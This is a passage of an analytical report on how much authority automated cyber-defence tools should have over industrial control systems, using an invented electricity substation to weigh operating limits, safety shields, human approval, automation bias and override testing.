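The contrast Collington and colleagues drew for BCS between a generating nuclear station and one in a planned outage shows why step 6 is necessary. Suppose a tool can isolate a server that gives operators some of their readings. While the station is generating, losing those readings might force the operators to shut the reactor down. During an outage the reactor is already off, so the same isolation does much less harm, but maintenance makes false alarms more common.

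Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack does 100 points of harm during both generation and an outage. During generation, isolation does 30 points of harm, so the tool should act if more than 30% of alarms are real. Half are, so it should act. During the outage, isolation does only 5 points of harm, which lowers the threshold to 5%. If false alarms become ten times as common while attacks stay the same, about 9% of alarms are real and the tool should still act. If they become thirty times as common, only about 3% are real and it shouldn't. The owner can't tell whether an outage calls for more or less automation without estimating how it changes both the harm from isolation and the share of alarms that are real.

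Some actions don't become safer in an outage. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, so cutting a link that operators need for cooling remains dangerous. An owner who writes one set of outage permissions for the whole station would miss this.

### The case for acting without approval

Waiting does harm when the alarm is real, as it did after the HSE's antivirus alert in Ireland. Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel argues in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act if limits are built in* (2026) that an organisation can automate the whole investigation and still have the response waiting for one person to approve it. He would have people set the thresholds and approve only the most serious actions, while the software isolates a single laptop on its own. In Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, Jacob Krell of the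 security company Suzu Labs similarly proposes approving whole classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, provided that each machine has a clear owner and staff have tested the rollback. Both men work for companies with an interest in this market, but neither would let software take broad or uncertain actions alone.

Slankamenac also suggests that leaders accept that perhaps one or two percent of automatic actions will be false positives, and have someone reverse them by hand. That may be realistic for laptops, but at the invented substation about 91% of gateway isolations would be mistaken. An executive who had agreed to two percent would feel misled after the first month, so the risk owner needs to know the expected share of mistakes for each type of action before agreeing to it.

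Researchers working on autonomous intelligent cyber-defence agents, which are meant partly for military equipment that may be out of contact with specialists, go further and claim that real-time human intervention may increase the harm. Suppose a tool has moved control traffic to a backup route and is about to cut the infected one. An operator who stops it at that point could leave the intruder connected to both.

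This is a good argument against interrupting a sequence at an arbitrary point, but a weaker one against requiring approval, because a person can approve the whole sequence before it starts if there is time. A designer could also let the tool pause only where stopping is safe. The argument is most persuasive when the attack moves faster than anyone can read an alert.

### What CISA and its partners advise

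CISA and ASD's ACSC state that following their December 2025 guide on AI in OT is voluntary. Their most direct advice on unattended action is to "limit" active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop, so the guide does not rule it out entirely. Their reasons are safety and latency. An AI system may be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements, even though speed is the usual argument for automation.

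Opening a breaker is clearly active control. Isolating a gateway is harder to classify, because it sends no command to the physical process but stops operators from sending theirs. A cautious owner would treat it as active control wherever operators depend on the link.

The agencies also give more specific advice that affects what a defence tool may do:

- Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false information.
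- Owners should be cautious with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where it changes control logic, safety thresholds or readings from a different sensor can create points at which a person steps in.
- Owners should know how many false alarms to expect and compare them with the base rate of real events.
- Any process that uses AI needs a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and owners should decide beforehand how poor the AI's output must be to trigger this.
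- Data should preferably flow out of the OT network to the AI system, without giving that system permanent access back in.

The advice about access is hard to reconcile with automated defence, since a tool that isolates a control gateway needs some way to reach it. The agencies list autonomous defence among the functions of the business network, several levels above the controllers. An owner could reduce the conflict by putting a simple switch at the boundary that accepts only a request to cut one link. The AI system would then have no general access to the equipment behind the switch.

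The guide focuses on machine learning and language models, but the agencies say that owners may also apply it to logic-based automation, such as tools that follow fixed rules. The guide's caution comes from vendors as well as officials, since Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products to industrial operators, contributed to it.

### What the NCSC advises

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, was more sceptical in September 2026. He begins the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the rest of Chismon's argument. An attacker's software can detect when an exploit has worked, but defence often has no clear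 sign of success. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, whereas a defensive mistake can break the live system it was meant to protect. Some board members, he says, would see little difference between an attack and a defensive mistake that takes down the same systems. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

He advises judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. Organisations should not rely on agentic defence yet and should keep improving their security in traditional ways. Many of the lowest-risk tasks involve advising a person without directly affecting a system, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

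Reach, impact and criticality all help with step 2 of the sorting procedure, and reversibility is step 3. Predictability is a useful addition, because an agentic tool may choose a different response to the same evidence. But the five criteria do not separately cover the time available or the state of the plant, so an owner who used only these criteria might rate an action the same during maintenance as in normal operation.

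Chismon also points out that any sorting procedure needs a way to prove that a supposedly low-risk action really is low-risk. Two of his research questions, reported by ITPro, are whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, and whether it could examine a program and establish every network call the program could ever make. The substation's distributor has the same difficulty. It may believe that the gateway carries only readings and commands for the control room, when a protection relay also sends messages through it. Faults are rare, so a month of recorded traffic might not include a message that the relay sends only during a fault. The distributor would do better to check the wiring and relay settings as well, and to test the isolation while a crew is present.

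The NCSC does not oppose automatic defence in principle. It is building Cyber Shield, a national programme that will first use AI to find weaknesses and later to contain breaches. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, this will need AI that system owners can authorise to make "significant real-time changes". The NCSC currently objects because nobody can yet show that such changes are safe enough. Under current advice from both the NCSC and CISA's partners, an owner could defend automatically isolating an ordinary laptop, would need good evidence for automatically isolating a gateway, and would struggle to justify letting a system operate a breaker without a person.

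### Giving authority in advance

Anyone who lets software isolate even one laptop consents to the action without knowing the circumstances in which it will happen. One proposal models this consent on a medical advance directive, in which people record, while they are well, which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide. Doctors follow these instructions without asking again, and the decision is still the patient's. A risk owner could likewise sign a directive for the tool, and the decision to isolate a machine would still be the owner's.

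The comparison is useful partly because the law already deals with directives that go wrong. In England, an advance refusal of treatment doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the patient didn't anticipate the current circumstances and that they would have affected the decision. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, the patient must state in writing that the refusal applies even if life is at risk, and sign it before a witness. An owner could copy both rules. The tool would lose its permission to act in conditions the directive doesn't describe, and a general signature wouldn't cover the gravest actions, such as cutting off electricity.

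English law lets patients refuse treatment in advance but not demand it. A distributor has a practical reason to treat a tool's permissions similarly. "Never disconnect the hospital" is sensible in nearly every situation, but whether to "isolate the gateway after an alarm" depends on many other conditions at the time. The distributor can therefore write its prohibitions quickly, but should spend much longer on its permissions.

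But a patient who signs an advance directive is deciding about their own body, while a distributor is deciding about other people's electricity. Someone who couldn't properly accept that risk at the time of the alarm can't accept it by signing six months earlier. A doctor is also usually there to notice if the directive doesn't fit, but the tool checks only the conditions somebody thought to enter. And unlike the patient, the risk owner can still decide. They may only be asleep, and somebody could telephone them if the attack is slow.

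The owner can therefore authorise automatic action in advance if they are entitled to accept the risk and the tool can reliably detect the conditions for acting. The directive should have an expiry date, and the owner should be able to withdraw it at any time.

### Operating limits in four dimensions

A tool can't follow a directive written in general terms, so the owner has to translate it into conditions that software can check. Kang and colleagues proposed a format for this in October 2026. Their SecODD framework borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. A manufacturer might approve a car to drive itself only on motorways in dry weather, so a person has to drive in any other conditions.

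For cyber defence, SecODD defines the limits by asset, time, data sensitivity and action. The permitted set is a subset of A × T × D × P, so it consists of approved combinations of these four. In Kang and colleagues' worked example for a company's security centre, the tool may be allowed to isolate an office laptop during normal operation but not during a migration.

| Dimension | Within the limits | Outside the limits | What happens outside |
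|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Test machines and test accounts | Live administrative roles, services that customers use | Two people must approve |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment, periods when changes are frozen | The tool only advises if information about changes is missing or out of date |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets | The tool needs explicit pre-authorisation |
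| Action | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across a whole organisation, change policy across several | The action is forbidden |

SecODD also sorts tools into three tiers. An advisory tool proposes actions and a person approves them. A reversible automated tool acts alone, but staff must be able to undo the action within a set time. A high-impact tool may take actions such as revoking credentials or quarantining data. It needs formal authorisation and independent validation, and must meet much stricter evidence rules. If a rollback rehearsal fails or takes too long, the tool loses its authority to act automatically until staff have tested it again. This is sensible, because a rollback that worked at installation may fail after two years of changes to the network.

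The tiers can be hard to apply. Kang and colleagues assign the reversible tier to the false-alarm scenario described earlier, but one of the tool's actions in that scenario is to freeze a software account, which is their own example of a high-impact action when the system is critical. An owner can avoid this difficulty by treating actions that run together as a group and giving the group the tier of its most harmful action.

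Another weakness is that SecODD lets the limits widen in an emergency. If there is a strong sign of ransomware and a recent check that the system can be trusted, the tool may be temporarily allowed to isolate live equipment that is normally off limits. In the same scenario, the apparent sign of ransomware came from an approved migration. That false alarm could therefore also have widened the tool's limits. An intruder could exploit this by imitating ransomware. It would be safer to require evidence from an independent source before widening the limits.

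Kang and colleagues examined SecODD by reasoning through two invented scenarios, without trying it in a working security centre. In the second, a tool locks out many users at once during maintenance, and after a review the tool loses its authority to revoke credentials across an organisation. The exercise shows that the framework can organise a review after a mistake, but not whether staff would keep the limits up to date or whether the limits would prevent mistakes.

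### A catalogue of safe actions and a shield

SecODD was written for security centres, and its example concerns computers and accounts. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a design for factories in which the tool can choose only from a catalogue of actions. It can record more network traffic, require a stronger login, set up decoy files, check commands to controllers more strictly, restrict some connections, ask for approval or do nothing. Most of these actions do not interfere with the physical process.

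Ghanem builds the catalogue from security controls the site already uses. Basic controls such as backups and network segmentation stay on all the time. Controls that staff can safely turn up or down become the tool's actions. A reinforcement-learning policy, trained in a simulation, chooses among these actions based on its estimate of what an intruder may have done. The policy gains points for reducing risk and loses points for disrupting operations, making needless changes or raising false alarms.

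Between the policy and the plant is a separate program called a shield. It checks each proposal against the plant's constraints, the rules for changes, the required approvals and whether a rollback is possible. In simplified form:

action carried out = the proposed action, if the shield permits it; otherwise a safe fallback

The fallback might be to change nothing, or only to increase passive monitoring. In the CAGE simulators, a penalty discourages harmful actions, but a learned agent may still choose one. Ghanem's score also includes a safety penalty, but the shield prevents this by blocking any forbidden action, however highly the policy rates it. The fallback is "safe" only in the sense that it won't disrupt production. If an intruder is about to change a controller, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

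Ghanem tested the design on a simulated precision-engineering company with 120 employees and 74 OT devices, including 12 controllers, two remote-access gateways and 18 networked sensors or similar devices. The simulated attacker used AI to write a convincing phishing message, stole an engineer's credentials, moved through the network and tried to change a controller's program. Ghanem ran four defence strategies against these attacks over 1,000 simulated episodes.

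| Strategy | Attacks that affected the physical process |
|---|---|
| Existing controls | 24.7% |
| Existing controls with fixed extra monitoring | 13.1% |
| Fixed rules that respond at set thresholds | 7.1% |
| Learned policy with the shield | 3.3% |

Ghanem found that the learned policy cut the average time to detect an attack by 74% and the average time to contain it by 71%, compared with the existing controls. Each strategy's averages include only the attacks it detected or contained, so they may cover different attacks. The fixed rules raised noticeably more false alarms and put a heavier burden on operations.

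These results are weak evidence about the shield itself, because all four strategies obeyed the same prohibitions: no active scanning of fragile controllers, no changes to safety logic and no blocking of critical traffic without approval. To measure the shield's effect, Ghanem would have needed to run the learned policy without it and count the harmful actions. The percentages also depend on the simulation's assumptions about how often each attack step succeeds or gets noticed, and the attacks all followed one general plan.

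In the table, fixed extra monitoring at the gateway and one workstation accounts for 11.6 of the 21.4 percentage points between the worst strategy and the best. If a similar result held in a real factory, an owner could get more than half the benefit without letting software choose any actions. The rest of the benefit came without letting software block critical traffic unattended. An owner who is unsure about automatic isolation could therefore start with the mild actions in the catalogue and see how much risk is left.

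### Operating limits for the substation

The electricity distributor can now write limits for its two actions. SecODD's data dimension matters little here, so the limits instead describe who depends on the equipment. All the values are invented.

| Limit | Isolate the control gateway | Open the breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Pre-authorised | Approval from the duty control engineer |
| Evidence | One alarm above the agreed threshold | Two independent sources, one of them a physical measurement, and signs of an attack that isolation would not stop |
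| State of the plant | Not while the maintenance schedule lists work at this substation | The same, and the hospital has confirmed that its generator is ready |
| People affected | No more than five substations isolated at once | Staff have contacted customers who rely on medical equipment, and a crew is on its way |
| Duration | One hour, then the gateway sends readings but accepts no commands until a person decides | Until the control engineer orders the breaker closed |
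| Never | Cut a link that carries protection messages | Act without approval, even in an emergency |

The gateway limits follow from the earlier calculations, in which a single alarm justified isolation as long as the distributor still had crews available. After an hour, letting the gateway send readings but not accept commands allows the control room to see the readings again while still preventing the intruder from sending instructions through it. The distributor would have to check that its gateway can do this.

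The two actions need to be considered together, because once the tool has isolated the gateway, the control room can't operate the breaker through it. An engineer who approves opening the breaker then needs another route to the substation, such as a separate communications link, or has to wait for the crew. A second link costs money and gives intruders another way in. The distributor may reasonably decide that only a crew on site can open the breaker during an attack, in which case the tool doesn't need access to the breaker.

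### When the maintenance schedule is missing

The maintenance planners keep their schedule in one system, which sends a copy to the defence tool every night. On Friday the transfer stops working, and nobody notices. On Monday the planners add a job for Tuesday, but the tool's copy doesn't include it.

On Tuesday morning a contractor logs in at the substation and begins to update the protection relays. The commands are unusual enough to push the score past the threshold, so the tool checks its limits. The schedule lists no work, fewer than five substations are offline, and the link carries no protection messages. Every limit is met, so the tool isolates the gateway.

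The action was wrong under the distributor's own rule. If maintenance makes false alarms ten times as common, the chance that this alarm is real falls from 9% to about 1%, below the 2% threshold. The harm is also greater than usual, because the control room can no longer monitor a substation where people are working.

The limits on the breaker may fail too. The relay update changes some electrical readings, so the physical measurement appears to confirm the alarm, although the update caused both. The control engineer can no longer see the substation and receives a request backed by two sources that look independent. They might refuse, or telephone the site first. But if their screen uses the same copy of the schedule, their approval adds less protection than the limits rely on.

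The mistake is in the words "not while the maintenance schedule lists work". If no schedule arrives, no work is listed, so the tool may act. In Kang and colleagues' worked example, the tool is limited to giving advice when information about changes is missing or out of date. A better limit would read: "only if a schedule received in the last 24 hours states that no work is planned at this substation". On Tuesday the tool would then have alerted the control room, and someone could have called the contractor. Ghanem's shield would need the same wording, because it checks proposals against rules about planned changes and can't apply those rules to work that hasn't been reported to it.

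The new wording lets an intruder who can block the nightly transfer stop the tool from acting alone. If the transfer fails by accident on one night in a hundred, the distributor loses very little protection, but an intruder would make sure the failure and the attack fell on the same night. The tool should therefore raise an alarm when the schedule is late, and the distributor should keep the planning system away from the office network, which intruders usually enter first.

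Even a perfect transfer won't include emergency repairs, because they aren't scheduled. A key switch on the substation wall would cover them. The crew turns it on when they arrive, and until they turn it off, the tool needs a person's approval before it isolates anything. Crews will sometimes forget to turn it off, so the switch should alert the control room if it is still on at the end of a shift.

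## Making human approval and override work

The control engineer in the last example had to judge a power cut from a screen that might use the same out-of-date schedule as the tool. An approval like that delays the response and adds almost nothing. A human check improves the outcome only if the person answers before most of the damage is done and catches mistakes the tool would have made. Researchers and companies have measured both, although many of the speed figures come from security vendors.

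### How much time an attack leaves

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, an interval known as "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells automated defence software, so it benefits if buyers believe people respond too slowly. Its figures also cover criminal intrusions in general, which may not resemble an attack on a substation.

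An engineer who answers in ten minutes would be in time for an attack of average speed. But a few very slow intrusions can raise the average, so it doesn't show how many attacks allow ten minutes for a response. Software can also be too slow. Microsoft's response at QNET took 128 seconds, far too long to stop a 27-second breakout.

Criminals who break in often pass their access to another group that does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, where Kutscher works. The 22 seconds is a poor guide to how long a person has to decide, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the original break-in, and the second group may still need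 time to find something worth damaging. However, a routine malware alert may now be the only early warning, and Kutscher advises treating it as urgent.

He also reports that intruders were inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. An operator can't use that time to decide whether to approve an isolation, because the decision can't start until there is an alarm, and by then the intruder may be about to act.

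The trade magazine POWER repeats Palo Alto Networks' claim that the fastest AI-assisted attacks go from first access to data theft in 25 minutes. CrowdStrike's fastest example took four minutes. The two suppliers may be measuring to different points, such as the start and the end of the theft, so an owner can't use either figure as a deadline.

Some steps, such as large file transfers, are still slow enough for people to handle. Lohn and colleagues conclude from this that people can keep doing some tasks themselves and guide the software during others. For the substation, the useful figure is the time between a typical alarm and the first serious harm. The distributor can estimate it by rehearsing attacks on its own equipment.

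### How long defenders take

Defenders in industrial plants usually take hours or days to respond to an incident. *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025), a SANS Institute press release, gives results from more than 330 practitioners. They detected almost half of incidents within 24 hours, but 19% of incidents took more than a month to fix. The press release gives the share contained within 48 hours as 60%, while a SANS blog post gives it as 55%.

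Detection was slower the following year. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that practitioners caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025. SANS's own blog put the 2025 figure at 49%, so the fall may be slightly smaller. SANS sells security training, and Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) lists Claroty, an OT security supplier, as a sponsor of the survey.

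Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, says organisations with comprehensive visibility of their OT networks took an average of 5 days to detect and contain ransomware on them, compared with an industry average of 42 days. Better monitoring probably helps, but organisations that pay for it are also likely to have more staff and better-divided networks.

Faster approval helps only when detection is already fast. If nobody notices an intruder for a day, cutting the approval time from ten minutes to ten seconds will make little difference. None of these surveys separates the time a person spends deciding from the time spent noticing, investigating and repairing, so the owner has to measure the decision time.

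### Whether people catch the tool's mistakes

A person can improve on an automated detector. In *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, Sommestad and Hunstad (2013) attacked five computer networks and compared the detector's alarms with those left after an administrator had filtered them. Filtering significantly increased the share of alarms that were real without significantly reducing the chance of detecting an attack. The result is encouraging, but the experiment is old, and the administrator only filtered alarms and did not have to decide whether to cut off a hospital.

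In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people who were not security analysts to classify alerts from recorded network traffic. Working alone, they were right 65.4% of the time and took 187 seconds per alert. With an assistant that suggested which evidence to examine, they were right 86.5% of the time and took 142 seconds. The assistant showed evidence for and against each explanation but did not recommend a verdict.

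Rejecting false alarms is the main reason to have a reviewer, but these participants rejected none of them without help and 53.8% with it. Professional operators would probably do better, but a distributor shouldn't assume that its staff reject 90% of false alarms just because they are experienced.

### Automation bias

People sometimes follow an automated recommendation even when their own judgement was right, which researchers call automation bias. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* reports an experiment that measured this bias in a decision that resembles approving a defensive action. Pathology practitioners estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue and decided whether it was above 25%, judging each case both independently and with an AI recommendation.

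*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports on 560 estimates made with AI. In 67 of them, the practitioner abandoned an independent judgement and adopted the AI's, moving the estimate across the 25% line. These switches corrected 29 mistakes but introduced 38, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. Similarly, a cyber-defence tool could improve operators' general understanding of an attack but persuade them to approve more needless isolations.

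*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar rate, about 7%, and may draw on the same participants. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but people who followed bad advice under pressure moved further towards it. The pressure came from a countdown, whereas real pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases. An operator with ten seconds to confirm an isolation faces time pressure more like that in the experiment than a pathologist does.

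Other experiments disagree about how common the problem is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none. Control engineers are experts with a great deal at stake, so they may be less prone to automation bias, but an engineer who has already handled dozens of alarms on a night shift may also want to finish quickly.

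Even good advice doesn't always help control-room operators. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), operators in a simulator worked either with prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures or with AI decision support. The AI group reacted and recovered faster in one scenario. In the most complex scenario, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms, by pressing a button to show they had seen them. They handled the problem no better.

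### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention or care after many alarms, most of them false. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a paper on a platform for testing security analysts, reports that false-alarm rates in intrusion detection are often above 95%. It cites earlier research in which operators performed worse when real events were rare and false alarms were frequent. About 91% of the substation's alarms are false, so its engineers would be at risk of alert fatigue.

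Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, used this kind of platform to test 51 participants in two groups. Half of the alarms shown to one group were false, compared with 86% for the other. The median participant in the second group was 40% slower and had 47% lower precision (the share of alarms they labelled as attacks that were attacks). The groups did not differ significantly in how many attacks they detected.

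The higher share of false alarms can explain the lower precision, even if reviewers were just as careful. Suppose that a reviewer always confirms 80% of real attacks and 30% of false alarms. When half of all alarms are false, 73% of the confirmed ones are real, but that falls to 30% when 86% of all alarms are false. The slower work is better evidence that a high false-alarm rate affects people, and the delay matters if an attack continues during checking. The experiment was too short to show what happens after a year of false alarms.

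Reviewing alarms also takes staff time. The substation detector raised 1,098 alarms per 100,000 events. Singh and colleagues measured 142 seconds per alert with assistance, and at that rate one person would need about 43 hours to check them all. A distributor that wants a careful decision on every alarm has to pay for those hours or reduce the number of alarms.

### What a check is worth at the substation

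The earlier calculation can include the reviewer. Every input here is invented. As before, 9% of alarms are real, an attack does 100 points of harm, isolating the gateway does 2 points and opening the breaker does 40. The value of acting immediately, compared with doing nothing, is the harm averted minus the harm of the action:

- Gateway: 0.09 × 100 − 2 = 7.0
- Breaker: 0.09 × 100 − 40 = −31

Now suppose an engineer checks each alarm before the system acts. During the delay, 30% of the avertable harm occurs, so a correct action averts 70 points instead of 100. The engineer approves 95% of justified actions and rejects 90% of false alarms. For an average alarm, the calculation has four steps.

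1. The chance that the alarm is real and the engineer approves the action is 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.0855.
2. The chance that it is false and the engineer approves anyway is 0.91 × 0.10 = 0.091.
3. The action therefore runs after 0.0855 + 0.091 = 0.1765 of alarms, or about one in six.
4. The average harm averted is 0.0855 × 70 = 5.985 points.

Subtracting the harm of the actions that run gives the value of checking:

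- Gateway: 5.985 − 0.1765 × 2 = about 5.6
- Breaker: 5.985 − 0.1765 × 40 = about −1.1

If the engineer rejects 97% of false alarms, step 2 becomes 0.91 × 0.03 = 0.0273 and the action runs after 11.28% of alarms. The breaker's value is then 5.985 − 0.1128 × 40, or about +1.5.

| Action | Act immediately | Check, rejecting 90% of false alarms | Check, rejecting 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the gateway | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
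| Open the breaker | −31 | −1.1 | +1.5 |

The check makes the gateway decision worse because a needless isolation does little harm, while the delay gives up a lot of protection. With this engineer, checking is better than isolating immediately only if the delay lets through less than about 14% of the avertable harm. Even with an engineer who never made a mistake, the limit would be about 20%.

For the breaker, the engineer's check prevents most of the damage from false alarms, but rejecting 90% of them still leaves the distributor slightly worse off than doing nothing. To break even, the engineer would have to reject about 93%. If the engineer rejected only 53.8%, as Singh and colleagues' participants did with help, the value would be about −14. Opening the breaker is still worth considering only for attacks that isolating the gateway wouldn't stop.

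A small amount of automation bias could eliminate the whole benefit. Suppose an engineer working alone would reject 97% of false alarms, but changes their mind in 7% of those cases after seeing the tool's recommendation. They would then reject about 90%, and the breaker's value would fall from +1.5 to about −1.1. The comparison with pathology is loose, because the 7% there was a share of all estimates, including those where the advice was right, so the share among cases with wrong advice must have been higher.

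The distributor can also isolate the gateway first and check afterwards. Suppose the engineer reconnects 90% of wrongly isolated gateways early enough to prevent half the harm, or 1 point each. That adds 0.91 × 0.90 × 1, or about 0.8 points. Suppose the engineer also wrongly reconnects the gateway after 5% of real attacks, losing all the protection. That subtracts 0.09 × 0.05 × 100, or about 0.5 points. The value rises from 7.0 to about 7.4, which is better than either alternative. For the breaker, the same approach would raise the value only from −31 to about −15, because override comes too late for some of the people who have lost power.

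Human approval can become less useful as the evidence behind an alarm gets stronger. With a second, independent detector, 91% of the alarms would be real. Opening the breaker immediately would be worth 51 points, and waiting for the engineer about 26. The distributor still has good reasons to require approval, since other people bear the harm and the two detectors may not be independent. But it should recognise that requiring approval slows the defence and, on these figures, makes it less valuable.

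### What the screen should show

An engineer can reject more false alarms if the screen shows information that the tool didn't use or couldn't interpret. Kang and colleagues propose showing the proposed action, the equipment it affects, whether the action is within operating limits, how uncertain the tool is, the consequences, whether rollback is available and how to override the action. For the substation, the screen also needs to show the number of people affected, the age of the evidence and the time available.

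| The engineer needs to know | Example for a request to open the breaker |
|---|---|
| What will happen, and to whom | 20,000 people and a hospital lose power; 14 customers use medical equipment at home |
| How often such alarms are real | About 1 in 11 |
| The evidence for and against | Unusual relay commands; a contractor's van is at the site |
| How old the information is | Maintenance schedule last received on Friday |
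| How long there is to decide | Damage is possible in about 20 minutes |
| How to reverse the action | A crew must close the breaker by hand, 40 minutes away |
| What else is possible | Isolate the gateway, telephone the contractor or refuse |

The tool should show this evidence before its recommendation, at least where the engineer has time to form a view. Singh and colleagues warn that delaying recommendations can reduce overreliance but may make experienced analysts trust the software too little. A distributor could test both arrangements with its own staff. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) counted how often participants in its experiment changed their first decision after reading an explanation. The distributor could use the same measure, but would also have to record whether each change was for the better.

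Software should reject requests outside operating limits before they reach a person. Help Net Security reports that Michael Hoffman of SANS recommends three controls for AI that adjusts industrial equipment, which are rejecting values outside the equipment's limits, capping how fast values can change, and asking a person to approve changes that affect safety. The substation tool should likewise discard any proposal outside its operating limits, so that the engineer spends the available minutes on requests that might be justified.

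### Who is on call

The reviewer has to understand both the electricity network and the attack. That may take two people, and they may not have worked together. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 74% of critical infrastructure operators had not integrated their IT and OT security operations, according to Help Net Security. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) reports that 82% of organisations lack clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should trigger a cyber investigation. A control engineer who sees strange readings may therefore not know whether to call the security team.

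Help Net Security reports that in a small SANS survey of security leaders, 83% required IT security staff to take part in industrial incident exercises, but only 58% required plant managers, engineers and operators to do so. In the main survey of practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk. If only one engineer can judge whether to open a breaker, the distributor has nobody to ask when that engineer is away.

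The person on call must also have the authority to decide. Lohn and colleagues note that human defenders rarely have full autonomy to act without further approval. If the engineer has to phone a manager, who then phones the hospital, the distributor has to count both calls in the delay. The distributor would do better to settle the criteria with the manager and the hospital beforehand.

Kang and colleagues' rule that two people must approve some actions helps only if each person reviews the evidence separately. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved an action may follow the colleague, much as they would follow the software.

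An intruder may also impersonate the person who gives approval. One in five respondents to SANS's survey on AI threats had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff, Help Net Security reports, and many plants approve field changes by telephone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice. The distributor should accept approval only through a login that the tool can verify. If the distributor needs a telephone backup, staff should call the approver back on a number they already have.

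### What happens if nobody answers

The risk owner has to decide what the tool should do when nobody answers an approval request, because both acting and waiting can do harm. The right rule depends on the action. If nobody answers a request to open the breaker, it should stay closed, since even an approved opening is barely worthwhile on the figures above. The tool can meanwhile contact a second engineer and suggest sending a crew.

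The gateway isolation starts without approval, so the danger is that nobody reviews it. The substation's operating limits reduce that danger by restoring the gateway's readings after an hour. If nobody has answered after several hours, the distributor may need to send someone to the site, because the control room still can't operate the equipment remotely.

An intruder who knows these rules could attack at night, disable the telephone system or trigger dozens of alarms to keep the engineer busy. The tool should therefore treat the loss of its connection to the engineer as a warning in itself. But losing the connection shouldn't give the tool new powers, because an intruder could then unlock them by cutting a cable.

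### Testing the override

An override button is useful only if pressing it changes what the equipment does. Orders can fail without warning, as many did in the CAGE 4 simulator. A tester at the substation should press the button and check at the gateway itself that the link is back. Someone should also time the process, including how long the engineer takes to log in.

Kang and colleagues require at least two independent ways to halt the tool, and halting has to reduce its authority. The distributor can test this by switching off the main route and halting the tool through the other. Routes that depend on the same office network aren't independent, because an attack on that network could disable both.

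Many organisations don't test this thoroughly. Only 14% of the leaders in SANS's small sample reported routine technical validation, such as safe simulated attacks, and 43% described theirs as ad hoc or missing major elements, according to Help Net Security. Among organisations that test their plans at least once a year and have fully integrated cyber resilience into them, 46% expect to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are the respondents' own predictions, so the difference may partly reflect confidence.

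A good drill also tests judgement. If the correct answer in every drill is to approve, staff will learn to approve. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method of injecting synthetic attacks into a security centre's systems to measure how well analysts identify and investigate them. The distributor could mix in harmless events, such as a contractor's late login, and count how many requests the engineer wrongly approves. In the experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), military cadets and members of the public had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, with advice that was sometimes wrong and came with high or low confidence. A substation drill could also vary the time limit and the accuracy and confidence of the advice, using a copy of the control-room screen.

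Records of everyday approvals can't replace these drills. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI assistant in a working security centre, the assistant's reasoning influenced the analysts, so they could not judge its accuracy independently. The analysts also chose which alerts to give it. The study suggests hiring independent analysts to redo some of the work. If the distributor's engineers approve 98% of requests, the tool may be excellent or the engineers may have stopped reading the requests, and only a separate review can show which.

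### The probability that someone can intervene

Kang and colleagues' SecODD framework turns human oversight into a number that an auditor can check:

P_int(s, t) = the probability of a qualified override within τ, given state s at time t

State s is either the SecODD tier in which the tool is working or a halt, and τ is the time the organisation allows for an override. Kang and colleagues would estimate the probability from records of how quickly staff acknowledge requests and how often the override channel works, and from confirmation that someone qualified is on call. In their example audit, the tool passes if 95% of overrides arrive within the limit and two people have approved any high-impact action.

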